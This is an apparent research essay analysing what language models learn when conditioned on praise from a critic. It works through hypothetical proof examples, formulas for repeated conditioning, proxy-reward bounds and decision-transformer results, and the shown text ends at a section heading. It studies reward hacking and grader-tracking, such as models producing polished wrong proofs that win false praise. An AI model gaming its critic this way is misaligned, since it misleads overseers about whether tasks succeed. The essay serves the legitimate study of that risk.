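# Conditioning language models on ideal praise: does the model learn the task or the critic's tastes?

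## Asking a model for the output that would be praised

Conditioning on praise is a way of training and prompting a language model. Developers collect the model's own answers to many tasks, get a written critique of each answer, and train the model to produce the answer when given the task and the critique. A user who wants a good answer then writes a favourable critique in the prompt, and the model generates an answer to fit it.

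In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the example of a request for a Python function called `flatten`, which has to return a flat list of integers, so `[1, [2, 3]]` becomes `[1, 2, 3]`. Before the request, the user writes "The code is correct, efficient and compact," even though there is no code yet. During training, the model saw many sentences like this, each next to an answer that a critic had already read, and it learned what kind of answer tends to go with them. The model returns a six-line function, which may be correct or may only look like the functions that the critic used to call correct. Most of those were correct, so the difference is easy to miss.

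### Raising a score and conditioning on an outcome

A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in a given situation. A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible outputs for a given prompt. The critic is the person or model that judges an output, in words or with a score. A reward is a numerical judgement that training uses to change the policy.

The usual way to train a model on judgements is reinforcement learning, which pushes the reward up. Lambert (2025) describes the common recipe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that can follow a user's questions. They collect people's preferences between outputs and train a separate reward model to predict them. The language model then generates outputs, the reward model rates them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make well-rated outputs more likely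 and badly rated ones less likely. After enough rounds, the language model produces high-scoring outputs by default, without being asked. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". The score stands in for what people wanted, and too much optimisation can raise it without giving them more of what they wanted.

A conditional model instead gives the probability of one thing given another, as an image generator does when it draws a picture to match a caption. Luo and colleagues take their inspiration from image generators. An image model trained on captioned pictures of a banana on a table and a man on a surfboard can draw a banana surfing, although no training picture showed one. Similarly, the hope is that a model trained on some code with the critique "correct but slow" and other code with "fast but buggy" might, on request, write code that is both correct and fast.

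This kind of training doesn't favour good answers. The model has to learn which answers go with which critiques, so a bad answer with a harsh critique is as useful an example as a good answer with a kind one. Whoever writes the prompt later chooses between good and bad answers by including a critique. A favourable critique in the prompt is a praise condition. A hostile one should bring out poor work, which Luo and colleagues note is rarely useful.

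One practical advantage of conditioning on critiques is that they hold more information than a number. Luo and colleagues point out that "redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" might both score 0.8, though they describe very different answers. They also argue that conditioning avoids the risk of reward hacking, where a model finds outputs that score well without being good. But they show that an ideal conditional model also maximises a kind of reward, one that grows with the probability of the praise, while staying close to the reference policy (the model that wrote the original answers). If the critic praises the wrong things, a model that conditions on that praise can still inherit the error.

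### An effect in training, an instruction in use

In training, the model writes a function and the critic then reads it, so the critique depends on the output. In use, the user freely chooses a critique before the model writes anything. Luo and colleagues describe the critique as a "dependent variable" in training that becomes an "independent variable" at test time. They count this as a strength of the method, since developers can train on whatever critiques come in and users can still choose the kind of answer they get.

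In the training data, "The code is correct" records that a particular critic wrote those words after reading some code, so it is evidence about the code only to the extent that the critic is reliable. But a user who types the same sentence into a prompt wants code that works. The training examples don't distinguish "correct" from "called correct by this critic", because every use of the word in a critique came from the critic.

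Before the model was trained on any critiques, it was trained on a great deal of ordinary text in which "correct" mostly means correct, and this may influence it towards the user's reading of the word. Only experiments can settle how strong this effect is compared with that of the critiques.

A single critique can mix the two kinds of evidence. In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, the critic is GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. It receives the known final answer to each problem, which is a gold label, meaning a trusted measure of task success that does not depend on the critic's opinion. Its instructions are to use that answer to judge correctness, but not logical rigour, completeness or clarity. A critique that reads "correct and rigorous" therefore combines a judgment based on the gold label with the critic's own impression of rigour.

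Some methods that train on critiques don't have this reversal. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes training examples made of a task, a critique of a first attempt, and a revised answer. The critique comes before the answer that the model learns to write, both in training and in use. The survey warns that such models may learn to follow critiques indiscriminately, including mistaken ones. The risk is different when a model is conditioned on praise. The user's critique can't be mistaken about an answer that doesn't exist yet, but the critiques in the training data can be, and the model learned how to respond to praise from them.

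### Three things the model could have learned

A model that responds well to a praise condition could be following any of three policies. A task-following policy aims to do what the task requires, whatever the critic would say about the output. A taste-following policy repeats features that the critic praised in training. Some of these features, such as a tidy layout or a confident tone, are the critic's tastes, meaning that they make praise more likely without making task success more likely. A critic-following policy produces whatever the critic now seems to reward, based on information about the critic from training or the prompt.

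Suppose the tasks are mathematical proofs, and the training problems were easy enough that the critic judged every proof correctly. The proofs it praised were sound, and they also happened to have numbered steps and a firm conclusion. If the model is then given a praise condition and asked to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even, all three policies produce a sound proof in numbered steps, and the critic likes all of them. Testing the policies on more problems this easy, even a thousand, would not distinguish them.

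A harder question is whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from zero upwards. It is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but not for n = 40, where it equals 1,681, or 41 times 41. A hurried critic might try the first dozen values, find only primes, and accept a proof that checks a few cases, claims to use induction and firmly concludes that the formula always gives a prime. That would be false praise, meaning a favourable critique of an output that fails the task.

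On this question, the task-following policy gives the counterexample, even if the critic is likely to dislike it. The taste-following policy gives numbered steps and a firm conclusion, and can easily produce the bad proof, since a proof can have both features whether or not its arithmetic is right. The critic-following policy gives the bad proof if its information about the critic suggests that the critic will like it. If the prompt is changed so that the critic is a computer program that will test the first thousand values, the critic-following policy switches to the counterexample, while the taste-following policy answers as before.

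| Policy | Easy problem, critic judges correctly | Prime question, hurried critic | Prime question, prompt announces a computer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-following | Sound proof | Counterexample | Counterexample |
| Taste-following | Sound proof | Confident wrong proof | Confident wrong proof |
| Critic-following | Sound proof | Confident wrong proof | Counterexample |

With the hurried critic, a wrong proof could come from either taste-following or critic-following. With the computer check, a counterexample could come from either task-following or critic-following. Identifying the policy therefore requires both situations. This also assumes that the model can find the counterexample. If it can't, a wrong proof is just a mistake and doesn't show what the model learned.

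Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, similarly distinguish repeating what earned reward from tracking the grader (their word for the critic). By their definition, a model is reward-seeking to the extent that it has an internal picture of its grader and adjusts what it does to its beliefs about what earns that grader's reward. A model can earn high rewards without doing this. One of their examples is a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. It relied on a feature that correlated with the right answer and had no representation of anyone's approval, which makes it much closer to taste-following. They also point out that a model pursuing the grader's judgement behaves identically to one pursuing the developers' intention as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

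*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* is the closest earlier attempt to sort the possibilities. It considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a reward model's score. Several quite different motivations would earn the maximum reward. The agent could seek reward itself, seek some later goal that good scores help it reach, or have a patchwork of narrow habits, each suited to part of its training. The motivation the developers intended does slightly worse wherever the reward is flawed, because an agent that cares only about correct code loses points on every faulty test. According to the essay, the intended motivation could still prevail, because training rarely reaches the maximum reward and the result depends heavily on what the model was like beforehand.

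That argument is about reinforcement learning and applies only partly to conditional training. When a model trains on existing pairs of answers and critiques, training strengthens policies that predict which answers received which critiques, not policies that earn praise. A flawed critic still matters, because predicting the data well requires reproducing the critic's mistakes. If the critic often called wrong proofs "correct", a model that fits the data will sometimes write a wrong proof when given that word.

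Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of inputs, so the same model might rely on habits that please users in ordinary chat and reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training. Their definition, like that of critic-following, covers both models that pursue approval for its own sake and models that pursue it for some further end, because the two look alike while somebody is grading.

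### The same ambiguity in eliciting latent knowledge

An older version of this problem concerns models that answer questions. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, which its owners watch through a camera. The system can carry out plans too complicated for the owners to follow, and some would leave the camera still showing the diamond after a thief had taken it. The owners want to ask the system whether the diamond is still there, so they train it to answer questions about simple cases where they are sure of the answer.

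This training could produce two kinds of model. A "direct translator" reports what the model's own knowledge implies, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. If the people who label the training cases never make mistakes, both models give the same answers and fit the training data equally well. Labelling mistakes make the human simulator fit better, because it copies them.

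*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates the problem for code. A model learns to label programs as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict in training is right, the model may have learned to predict either correctness or the engineer's verdicts, and these differ on programs whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to catch. Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that training may produce a model that simulates the evaluator if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and if the training method does not favor one model over another when both are equally capable on the training cases.

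The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, and real training favours some functions that fit the data over others. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that neural networks tend to learn simple functions. With nearly accurate feedback, the intended behaviour might be the simplest function that fits. But some errors are simple too. If a critic tends to reward agreement with the user, "agree with the user" is a short rule that explains much of the data. Harris and colleagues propose conditioning on a description of an ideal evaluator, which is similar to conditioning on praise.

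The human simulator corresponds roughly to the critic-following policy, except that the simulator reports a judgement and the critic-following policy writes something to obtain it. Taste-following has no counterpart in the original pair, though it may be the most likely outcome for a model that has learned a critic's habits without any general picture of the critic.

A model that earns more praise could be following any of the three policies, and so could a model that solves more problems, if the critic is mostly right. Evidence about praise conditions therefore has to come from cases where the critic's preferences conflict with what the task requires. Experiments need to test what the model writes when a wrong output would win the praise, and whether it writes something else when given evidence that the critic's preferences have changed.

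## What conditioning on praise computes

Take a model that writes short proofs and a critic that reads each one and either praises it or doesn't. A proof can be correct or wrong. It can also be polished, with numbered steps and a firm conclusion, or plain. Suppose that the reference policy and the critic behave like this:

| Proof | Share of the reference policy's outputs | Chance that the critic praises it |
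|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 30% | 0.60 |
| Correct, polished | 10% | 0.90 |
| Wrong, plain | 45% | 0.10 |
| Wrong, polished | 15% | 0.95 |

The numbers are hypothetical, but such a critic is easy to imagine. It praises 67.5% of the correct proofs and about 31% of the wrong ones, but it praises polished wrong proofs slightly more often than equally polished correct ones. A wrong proof can win this extra praise by claiming more than is true, like the one that concluded that n² + n + 41 is always prime.

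The reference policy succeeds on 40% of its attempts. When a user asks for a proof that would earn praise, the effect on that rate depends on what an ideal conditional model does with the request.

### The ideal conditional policy

In a hypothetical sample of 10,000 proofs from the reference policy, the critic praises 1,800 of the 3,000 correct plain proofs, 900 of the 1,000 correct polished ones, 450 of the 4,500 wrong plain ones and 1,425 of the 1,500 wrong polished ones. Of the 4,575 praised proofs, 2,700 (59.0%) are correct. A model that has learned perfectly which proofs go with which critiques will produce the same mixture when conditioned on praise, so its success rate will also be 59.0%.

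In general, this is Bayes' theorem. Let x be the task, o an output and c+ the praise. The reference policy writes o with probability π_ref(o | x), and the critic then gives that praise with probability p(c+ | x, o). The ideal conditional policy is

π(o | x, c+) = π_ref(o | x) · p(c+ | x, o) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(o | x) · p(c+ | x, o) over all outputs. Z(x) is the reference policy's overall praise rate on the task, 0.4575 in the example, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

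Luo and colleagues call a model that approximates this formula a feedback-conditional policy (FCP). Their training raises the log probability of each output given its task and critique, and they show that the best possible model under this objective matches the formula for every critique that can occur in the data. Training uses the critiques themselves, so nobody has to work out p(c+ | x, o), which human critics don't provide.

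The formula includes the reference policy and the critic's behaviour, but not task success. If the critic is equally likely to praise two outputs, conditioning leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, even if one is right and the other wrong. In the example, conditioning multiplies the share of correct plain proofs by 0.60/0.4575, or about 1.3, and the share of wrong polished proofs by 0.95/0.4575, or about 2.1.

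Some faults in a critic are harmless. If a critic praises every output half as often, Z(x) also halves and the policy stays the same. The critic affects the policy only through how much more often it praises one output than another.

The formula also limits what one request can do. An output that the reference policy never writes still has probability zero, so conditioning can't produce a proof that the policy could never write. And since no probability of praise exceeds one, no output can become more than 1/Z(x) times as common. Here that limit is about 2.2. If the critic gives some kind of praise to only one output in a thousand, the limit is a thousand, so a few outputs that happen to get that praise could make up most of what the model writes.

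### The same policy as a reward maximiser

The ideal conditional policy also solves an optimisation problem like the one in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward is the logarithm of the probability of praise, and there is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(o | x) / π_ref(o | x)) over the outputs of the new policy π. It is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as the new policy favours outputs that the reference policy seldom writes. The quantity to maximise is

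E_π[log p(c+ | x, o)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E_π means the average over the outputs of π. Both terms are averages over the same outputs, so they combine into one:

E_π[log(π_ref(o | x) · p(c+ | x, o) / π(o | x))]

By the first formula, the product π_ref(o | x) · p(c+ | x, o) equals Z(x) times the ideal conditional policy. Substituting this gives

log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π(· | x, c+))

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is a divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if π is the ideal conditional policy. That policy is therefore the unique maximizer. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short version of this proof for general rewards and notes that the same argument justifies variational inference, a standard way of approximating Bayesian calculations.

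In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) start with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a coefficient β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. They show that the optimal policy is the original model reweighted by exp(reward/β), so the original model acts as a prior and the reward acts as evidence. Conditioning on praise is the case where the reward is log p(c+ | x, o) and β is 1. Developers can tune β in reinforcement learning, but not in a single round of exact conditioning.

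Because the reward is the logarithm of the chance of praise, raising that chance from 0.1 to 0.6 adds about 1.8 to the reward, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds only about 0.05. The first round therefore mainly removes proofs that the critic seldom praises, and has little effect on the choice between proofs that the critic nearly always praises.

Korbak and colleagues also distinguish two ways such a method can fail. Developers may choose the wrong target, or training may approximate the right target badly. A critic that gives false praise causes the first failure. More data and a bigger model don't fix this, because they bring the policy closer to a formula that contains the critic's mistakes.

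Conditioning on praise causes no problem if the critic makes no mistakes. Luo and colleagues work out the case where the critic praises every correct output and no wrong ones. The ideal policy then produces only correct outputs, in the same relative proportions as before, so one round would raise the share of correct outputs in the example from 40% to 100%.

### How one round changes success

For an imperfect critic, the change in success follows from a short calculation. Let s(o) be 1 if an output succeeds and 0 if it fails, and write p for the probability of praise. Conditioning multiplies the share of each output by p/E[p], where E is the average over the reference policy's outputs. The new success rate is therefore E[s · p]/E[p]. Subtracting the old rate, E[s], gives

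change in success = Cov(s, p) / E[p]

Cov is the covariance, E[s · p] − E[s] · E[p], which is positive if successful outputs tend to get more praise. In the example it is 0.27 − 0.40 × 0.4575, or 0.087. Dividing by 0.4575 gives 0.190, which raises the success rate from 40% to 59.0%.

Evolutionary biologists use the same equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how selection changes the average value of a trait in a population. Here, the outputs correspond to organisms and the probability of praise corresponds to fitness. Frank's *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) relates the equation to Bayesian updating in general, with the likelihood in place of fitness.

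Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the equation for any training step that changes the probabilities of a model's outputs. The full Price equation has a second term for changes in the trait of an individual output. That term is zero for a property of the text itself, since a wrong proof is wrong whichever version of the model wrote it. This leaves the covariance term, through which a trait can become more common even though the reward doesn't explicitly include it. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

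They tested it on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, trained on multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was right. Each prompt also contained another person's suggested answer, and the researchers varied how often the suggestion was correct. When suggestions were correct at least half the time in training, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When they were correct 10% or 25% of the time, or absent, the model showed almost no such tendency. The sum of the covariances over the 100 training steps predicted the change in this tendency to within 0.033 in every condition.

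The reward in that experiment measured the task perfectly, but it also reinforced a bad habit because the habit often accompanied right answers. Conditioning on praise selects for praise instead of task success, so task success may or may not increase as a side effect.

Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes, not to forecast them. The covariance depends on the current mixture of outputs, which changes each round. In the example, the covariance falls from 0.087 to −0.011 after one round, although the critic stays the same, because the wrong proofs are different. At first, three quarters of them are plain, and the critic usually rejects plain wrong proofs. After one round, about three quarters are polished. The critic now praises 75% of the wrong proofs and 70% of the correct ones, so another round of the same selection lowers success.

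### Asking again and again

Developers can repeat the procedure by having the model generate outputs under the praise condition, collecting the critic's responses, and training the model on the new pairs. Luo and colleagues do this in the second stage of their method. They pair each output with the critique it actually received, which may differ from the one in the prompt, and argue that this teaches the model where asking for praise fails to bring it. The extra training corrects mismatches between the praise in the prompt and the critic's response, but not between the critic's response and the truth.

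Suppose that the praise condition and the critic stay fixed and that the model fits the data exactly in every round. The second round starts from a policy that already contains one factor of p(c+ | x, o), and conditioning multiplies in another. After k rounds, the policy is

π_k(o | x) ∝ π_ref(o | x) · p(c+ | x, o)^k

where ∝ means "proportional to". By the earlier result, this policy maximises the same reward with a KL penalty only 1/k as large. Each round makes moving away from the reference policy cheaper, and nobody has to change a setting for this to happen.

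Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, found the same pattern in image generation. Services such as Midjourney offer four pictures for a prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. The chosen pictures then end up in datasets used to train later models. Ferbach and colleagues assume that users choose one of K pictures and are more likely to choose one with a higher reward, meaning one they like better. As K grows large, t rounds of retraining on the chosen pictures become equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback with β = 1/t. They prove that the model eventually produces only pictures with the highest reward that the original model could reach. With a small K the change is more gradual, because a picture's probability can grow at most K-fold in a round. Mixing in original data at every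 round also limits how far the model moves from where it started.

For the proofs, six rounds look like this:

| Rounds | Praise rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 72% | 59.0% |
| 2 | 81% | 57.5% |
| 3 | 85% | 51.6% |
| 4 | 88% | 46.1% |
| 5 | 89% | 41.5% |
| 6 | 91% | 37.8% |

The praise rate rises every round, but success peaks after the first and ends below its starting point. By the sixth round, 62% of the proofs are wrong and polished, 30% are correct and polished, 8% are correct and plain, and almost none are wrong and plain. If the rounds continued forever, success would fall toward zero, because 0.90 to a high power becomes negligible next to 0.95 to the same power. The two numbers are close, so the fall would be slow, and success would still be about 18% after twenty rounds.

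If the critic praises wrong polished proofs half the time instead of 95% of the time, and nothing else changes, success rises from 40% to 69.2, 81.8, 87.8, 91.7, 94.6 and 96.6% over six rounds. The critic still favors polish and often praises wrong proofs, but the model improves anyway. It also learns the critic's taste for polish. After six rounds, 76% of its proofs are both correct and polished, up from 10% at the start, although polish never made a proof more likely to be correct.

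The praise rate rises from 39% to 83% with the better critic and from 46% to 91% with the worse one, even though success collapses with the worse critic. Developers who looked only at the praise rate couldn't tell which critic they had, and they would prefer the run with the worse one.

### When more selection starts to hurt

A flawed critic doesn't always produce a rise followed by a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple case of a score that equals the true reward plus a constant. This score ranks every output correctly, so picking the highest-scoring outputs does no damage. The critic who is half as generous to everyone is an example, since halving a probability subtracts a constant from its logarithm.

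Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study methods that sample several outputs and favour those with a high score. They describe how the true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as selection gets stronger. For one of their methods, they show that the turning point comes where the covariance between the true reward and the score is zero. This agrees with the proofs, where the covariance changes sign after the first round.

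They also state a theorem that, for a broad class of selection methods that includes repeated conditioning, the true reward has at most one turning point, however it relates to the score. This seems too strong. If the chance of praise for wrong but polished proofs is 0.85, success has two turning points: it rises to 62.6% after two rounds, falls to 53.9% after seven, and then rises again towards 100%.

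The four kinds of proof can be listed from least to most praised. With 0.50 for wrong polished proofs, the order is wrong, wrong, correct, correct, and success always rises with stronger selection. With 0.95, the order is wrong, correct, correct, wrong, so success rises and then falls. With 0.85, it is wrong, correct, wrong, correct, so success can change direction a second time. The one-turn result does hold for repeated conditioning if success changes direction at most once along this list.

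Khalaf and colleagues show that selecting responses by a score can reduce the true reward even when the two disagree only among the highest-scoring responses. In one experiment, they generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and used a score that matched the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where they reversed the relation. As n grew, taking the best of n responses by that score first improved the true reward and then reduced it. With disagreement on only the top 5%, tuning the strength of selection gave about 10% more true reward than always taking the top response, once n reached about 50. But finding the right strength required a sample of outputs with true rewards. The proof-writing developers would likewise need some gold labels to learn that they should stop after one round.

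### Russo's guarantee

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) considers methods that collect attempts, keep the successful ones and train a policy to imitate them. It proves that exact conditioning on success can never lower the success rate.

Russo derives this result from a trust-region problem, in which the goal is to find the largest improvement within a limited distance of the current policy. The distance is limited because evidence from the current policy's attempts becomes less reliable further away. He shows that conditioning on success solves such a problem exactly, where the distance is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference policy's choices. The data, not the developers, determine the size of the region. It equals what Russo calls action-influence, the variance of the success probability across choices divided by the square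 of its mean. If every choice is about equally likely to succeed, the region is tiny and the policy barely changes.

His example is a choice between two slot machine arms that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. If a policy starts by pulling each arm equally often, conditioning on success makes it pull them 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Its success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%, although always pulling the better arm would give 50.5%. Russo regards this excessive caution as the method's characteristic failure. The failure is at least easy to notice, because the policy hardly changes.

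Each choice a language model makes can be a single token (a word or piece of a word) or a whole answer. If it is a token, the theorem concerns a first-order estimate of the improvement, and Russo proves separately that the actual success probability doesn't fall at any point in the text. If it is a whole answer, the conditioned policy has the highest success rate of all policies within the allowed distance, and the relative improvement, the distance moved and the action-influence are equal.

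The same policy can solve both this problem and the earlier one with the KL penalty because the KL version uses the logarithm of the probability as its reward, while the chi-squared version uses the probability itself. Russo's version makes it easier to see that rare outputs can reach only a small probability. For a fixed limit on the divergence, the highest probability that an output with original probability δ can reach is proportional to √δ for chi-squared and to 1/log(1/δ) for KL. For an output that appears once in a million attempts, these are about 0.001 and 0.07, before constants that depend on the limit.

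In the proof example, "success" in Russo's sense is praise, because the model conditions on praise. The action-influence is 0.571, so the praise rate should rise by 57.1%, and it does, from 45.75% to 71.9%. Putting praise in place of task success in the covariance formula turns the covariance into the variance of praise, so the change in the praise rate is Var(p)/E[p], which can't be negative. This guarantee doesn't extend to task success, whose change is Cov(s, p)/E[p] and can have either sign.

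Russo treats this situation as conditioning on a proxy, meaning a stand-in for the success that people care about. His Proposition 7.1 compares the gain in real success from conditioning on the proxy with the gain from conditioning on real success:

gain from the proxy / gain from real success = √(action-influence on the proxy / action-influence on real success) × correlation

The correlation is between how much each choice improves the chance of real success and how much it improves the chance of meeting the proxy. For the proofs, the action-influence is 0.571 for praise and 1.5 for correctness, and the correlation is 0.51. Multiplying √(0.571/1.5) by 0.51 gives 0.317. Conditioning on correctness would raise success from 40% to 100%, a gain of 60 percentage points. Conditioning on praise gives 0.317 of that gain, or 19 points.

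The square root is never negative, so whether task success rises or falls depends only on the sign of the correlation. Conditioning on a proxy can even improve the task more than conditioning on real success, if the proxy separates the choices more sharply and stays well correlated with the task. Russo shows this with a bandit whose proxy is a return above a threshold. In the proof example, the correlation drops from 0.51 to −0.09 after one round, so the next round improves praise, as the theorem guarantees, but lowers success.

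Russo suggests estimating the improvement from the distance between the old and new policies, since computing that distance requires no new attempts or labels. For a model conditioned on praise, the distance estimates only the improvement in praise. In the second round, the estimate would be a gain of about 13%, which is right for the praise rate, but success falls from 59.0% to 57.5%.

Developers who know how well praise tracks success under the reference policy can get a weaker guarantee for the task itself. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward in a base policy's behaviour, and reward hacking as optimising the proxy until the true reward is lower than the base policy's. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes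 when people drive normally, but a policy that maximises it blocks the on-ramps to keep the highway fast. Human drivers almost never do that, so the problem doesn't show up in their behaviour.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy, and r for their correlation, the bound is

improvement in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [improvement in proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

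where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. Moving further away costs more when the correlation is weak. Applied to the proofs, with r = 0.51, the bound guarantees a success rate of at least 43.3% after four rounds, which is still better than the original 40%. After five rounds it guarantees only 38.7%. The actual rates are 46.1% and 41.5%, and success drops below 40% in the sixth round. The bound gives a useful stopping rule in this case, though it would let the developers go well past the best point, which was the first round.

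### What the formulas assume

All of this assumes that the model fits its data exactly. Russo also bounds the effect of imperfect fitting. For text generation, if the trained model's loss exceeds the ideal policy's by Δ, their success rates differ by at most √(Δ/2). His proof works for any event that depends on the output, so the bound covers both the praise rate and task success. It is rather loose in practice because the loss adds up over a whole answer. A total excess of only 0.02, or 0.00004 per token in a 500-token answer, allows a difference of ten percentage points.

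A model that fits the training data imperfectly could produce correct proofs more often than one that fits it exactly. In the example, 41% of the praised proofs are wrong, so a model that fits exactly can't purely follow the task and produce only correct proofs when conditioned on praise. But a model that had learned from ordinary text what "correct" usually means might fail to copy some of the critic's mistakes, which could raise its success rate above 59.0%. The formula doesn't determine whether real models err in this direction.

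The praise condition must also occur in the data. If the critic never gave a particular kind of praise to any of the reference policy's outputs on a task, Z(x) is zero and the formula divides zero by zero, so the ideal conditional policy is undefined. This affects requests like the earlier one for code that is both correct and fast, if no training critique combined the two. The model then has to generalise from other tasks and from the meaning of the words, and the result could be task-following, taste-following or critic-following.

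For repeated rounds, the simple power law also assumes that the condition stays fixed. Luo and colleagues draw each condition from a pool of favourable critiques, so each round starts from a mixture of policies conditioned on different critiques. Later policies then contain products of different praise probabilities, and the power law no longer holds exactly. Variety in the pool could limit the growth of mistakes if different kinds of praise favour different mistakes. But if the same polished but wrong proof attracts every kind of praise, its share will still grow with each round.

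## What decision transformers show about asking for high scores

Before anyone conditioned language models on critiques, researchers tried the same idea on games and simulated robots. In place of a critique, they used the return, which is the sum of all the rewards in an attempt. A return-conditioned policy learns to predict actions from the current state and the return that followed, and the user then prompts it with a high return. Researchers can easily check whether asking for a high return produces one, because they can run the policy in a simulator as often as they like.

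### Turning rewards into commands

Most reinforcement learning methods predict rewards and favour the actions with the best predictions. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed making the reward an input instead. The policy receives a command such as "get this much reward within this much time" and has to produce actions that fulfil it. The training examples come from the agent's own past, since any stretch of behaviour shows how to get the reward the agent got in that time. A record of only 1,000 steps contains about half a million such stretches. One of Schmidhuber's suggestions for using the trained policy is to ask for twice the highest total reward so far.

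Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied a similar idea to a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They wrote each recorded attempt as a sequence:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here, s is a state, a is an action, and R is the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the attempt. If an attempt earns rewards of 0, 2 and 1, its returns-to-go are 3, 3 and 1. The network reads the sequence up to each state and learns to predict the action that came next. Bad attempts are useful training examples too, as they are with critiques.

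At test time there is no recorded return, so the user supplies a target, such as an expert's score. The network chooses an action, the simulator produces a reward and a new state, and the program subtracts the reward from the target before the next step. If the target is 3 and the first reward is 2, the next return-to-go is 1. A praise condition doesn't need to be updated this way, because the critic judges only the finished answer.

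An example from Chen and colleagues shows the method's appeal. They trained a network on random walks through a graph, with a reward of −1 for every step spent away from the goal. Most random walks wander, but a few happen to be short. When they prompted the network with the highest possible returns, it produced shortest paths, although the data contained no expert demonstrations.

### How the early results have held up

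Decision Transformer's results looked strong in 2021. On D4RL, a benchmark of recorded attempts at controlling simulated robots, it averaged 74.7 on the walking and running tasks, where 100 is an expert's score. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a leading method that estimates the value of each action, averaged 63.9. In another test, the agent had to pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later. After training on 10,000 random attempts, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL 13.3%.

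But the same paper included a much simpler method that did about as well. It trains a network to copy only the best attempts, with no return in the input. On the key-and-door task, a network that copied only the successful attempts succeeded 95.1% of the time. On D4RL, copying the top 10% was about level with Decision Transformer. The simpler method did far worse on Atari games, where there was little data, and Chen and colleagues concluded that low-scoring attempts can help when data is scarce.

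Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) revisited this comparison in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, using data in which each attempt gets a single score at the end, the case most like a critic judging a finished answer. Copying the top 10% of attempts with a small network beat Decision Transformer on seven of nine D4RL datasets, with an average score of 78.2 against 75.4, and training took about a third of the time. The difference in averages is smaller than the typical spread between runs, so the two methods are roughly equal.

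Their explanation is that a single final score only identifies which attempts were good, and a filter can do the same. If so, a model conditioned on a bare verdict of "good" should behave much like a model trained only on the praised answers. A detailed critique carries more information, so the comparison applies less to that case.

### The gambling task

In Atari games and robot simulations, the same actions lead to nearly the same results. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) studied what happens when results depend partly on chance in *You Can't Count on Luck*.

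In the simplest task, each attempt is a single choice among three actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. Half of the time, the small gamble also gives a reward of 1, but its losses are so large that its average reward is −2.5. The large gamble averages −5 and never gives exactly 1. The training data comes from a policy that chooses each action a third of the time.

Suppose that the data contains 600 attempts, 200 with each action, and that the user asks for a return of 1. All 200 safe attempts returned 1, and so did about 100 of the small gambles. A third of the attempts that returned 1 were therefore small gambles, and a policy that has learned the data perfectly will take the small gamble a third of the time. It copies the decision to gamble but can't copy the luck. Its average return is

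(1/3) × (−2.5) + (2/3) × 1 = −0.17

although the safe action would have given the requested return every time. More data of the same kind makes no difference, because a third of the attempts that returned 1 would still be gambles.

A policy optimized to get a return of 1 would always take the safe action. The return-conditioned policy reproduces the actions that tended to come before that return, so it is more like a taste-following policy than a critic-following one. This is only weak evidence about language models, because they have learned much that a small network trained on three actions has not.

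The result is consistent with Russo's guarantee. The chance of a return of exactly 1 rises from 50% to 83%, and the average return rises from about −2.2 to −0.17. More of the old data doesn't help, but new data from the conditioned policy does. If the developers let that policy make new attempts and condition on a return of 1 again, gambles fall to a fifth of attempts and the average return rises to 0.3. After another round, gambles are a ninth of attempts and the average return is 0.61.

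### Conditioning on average returns

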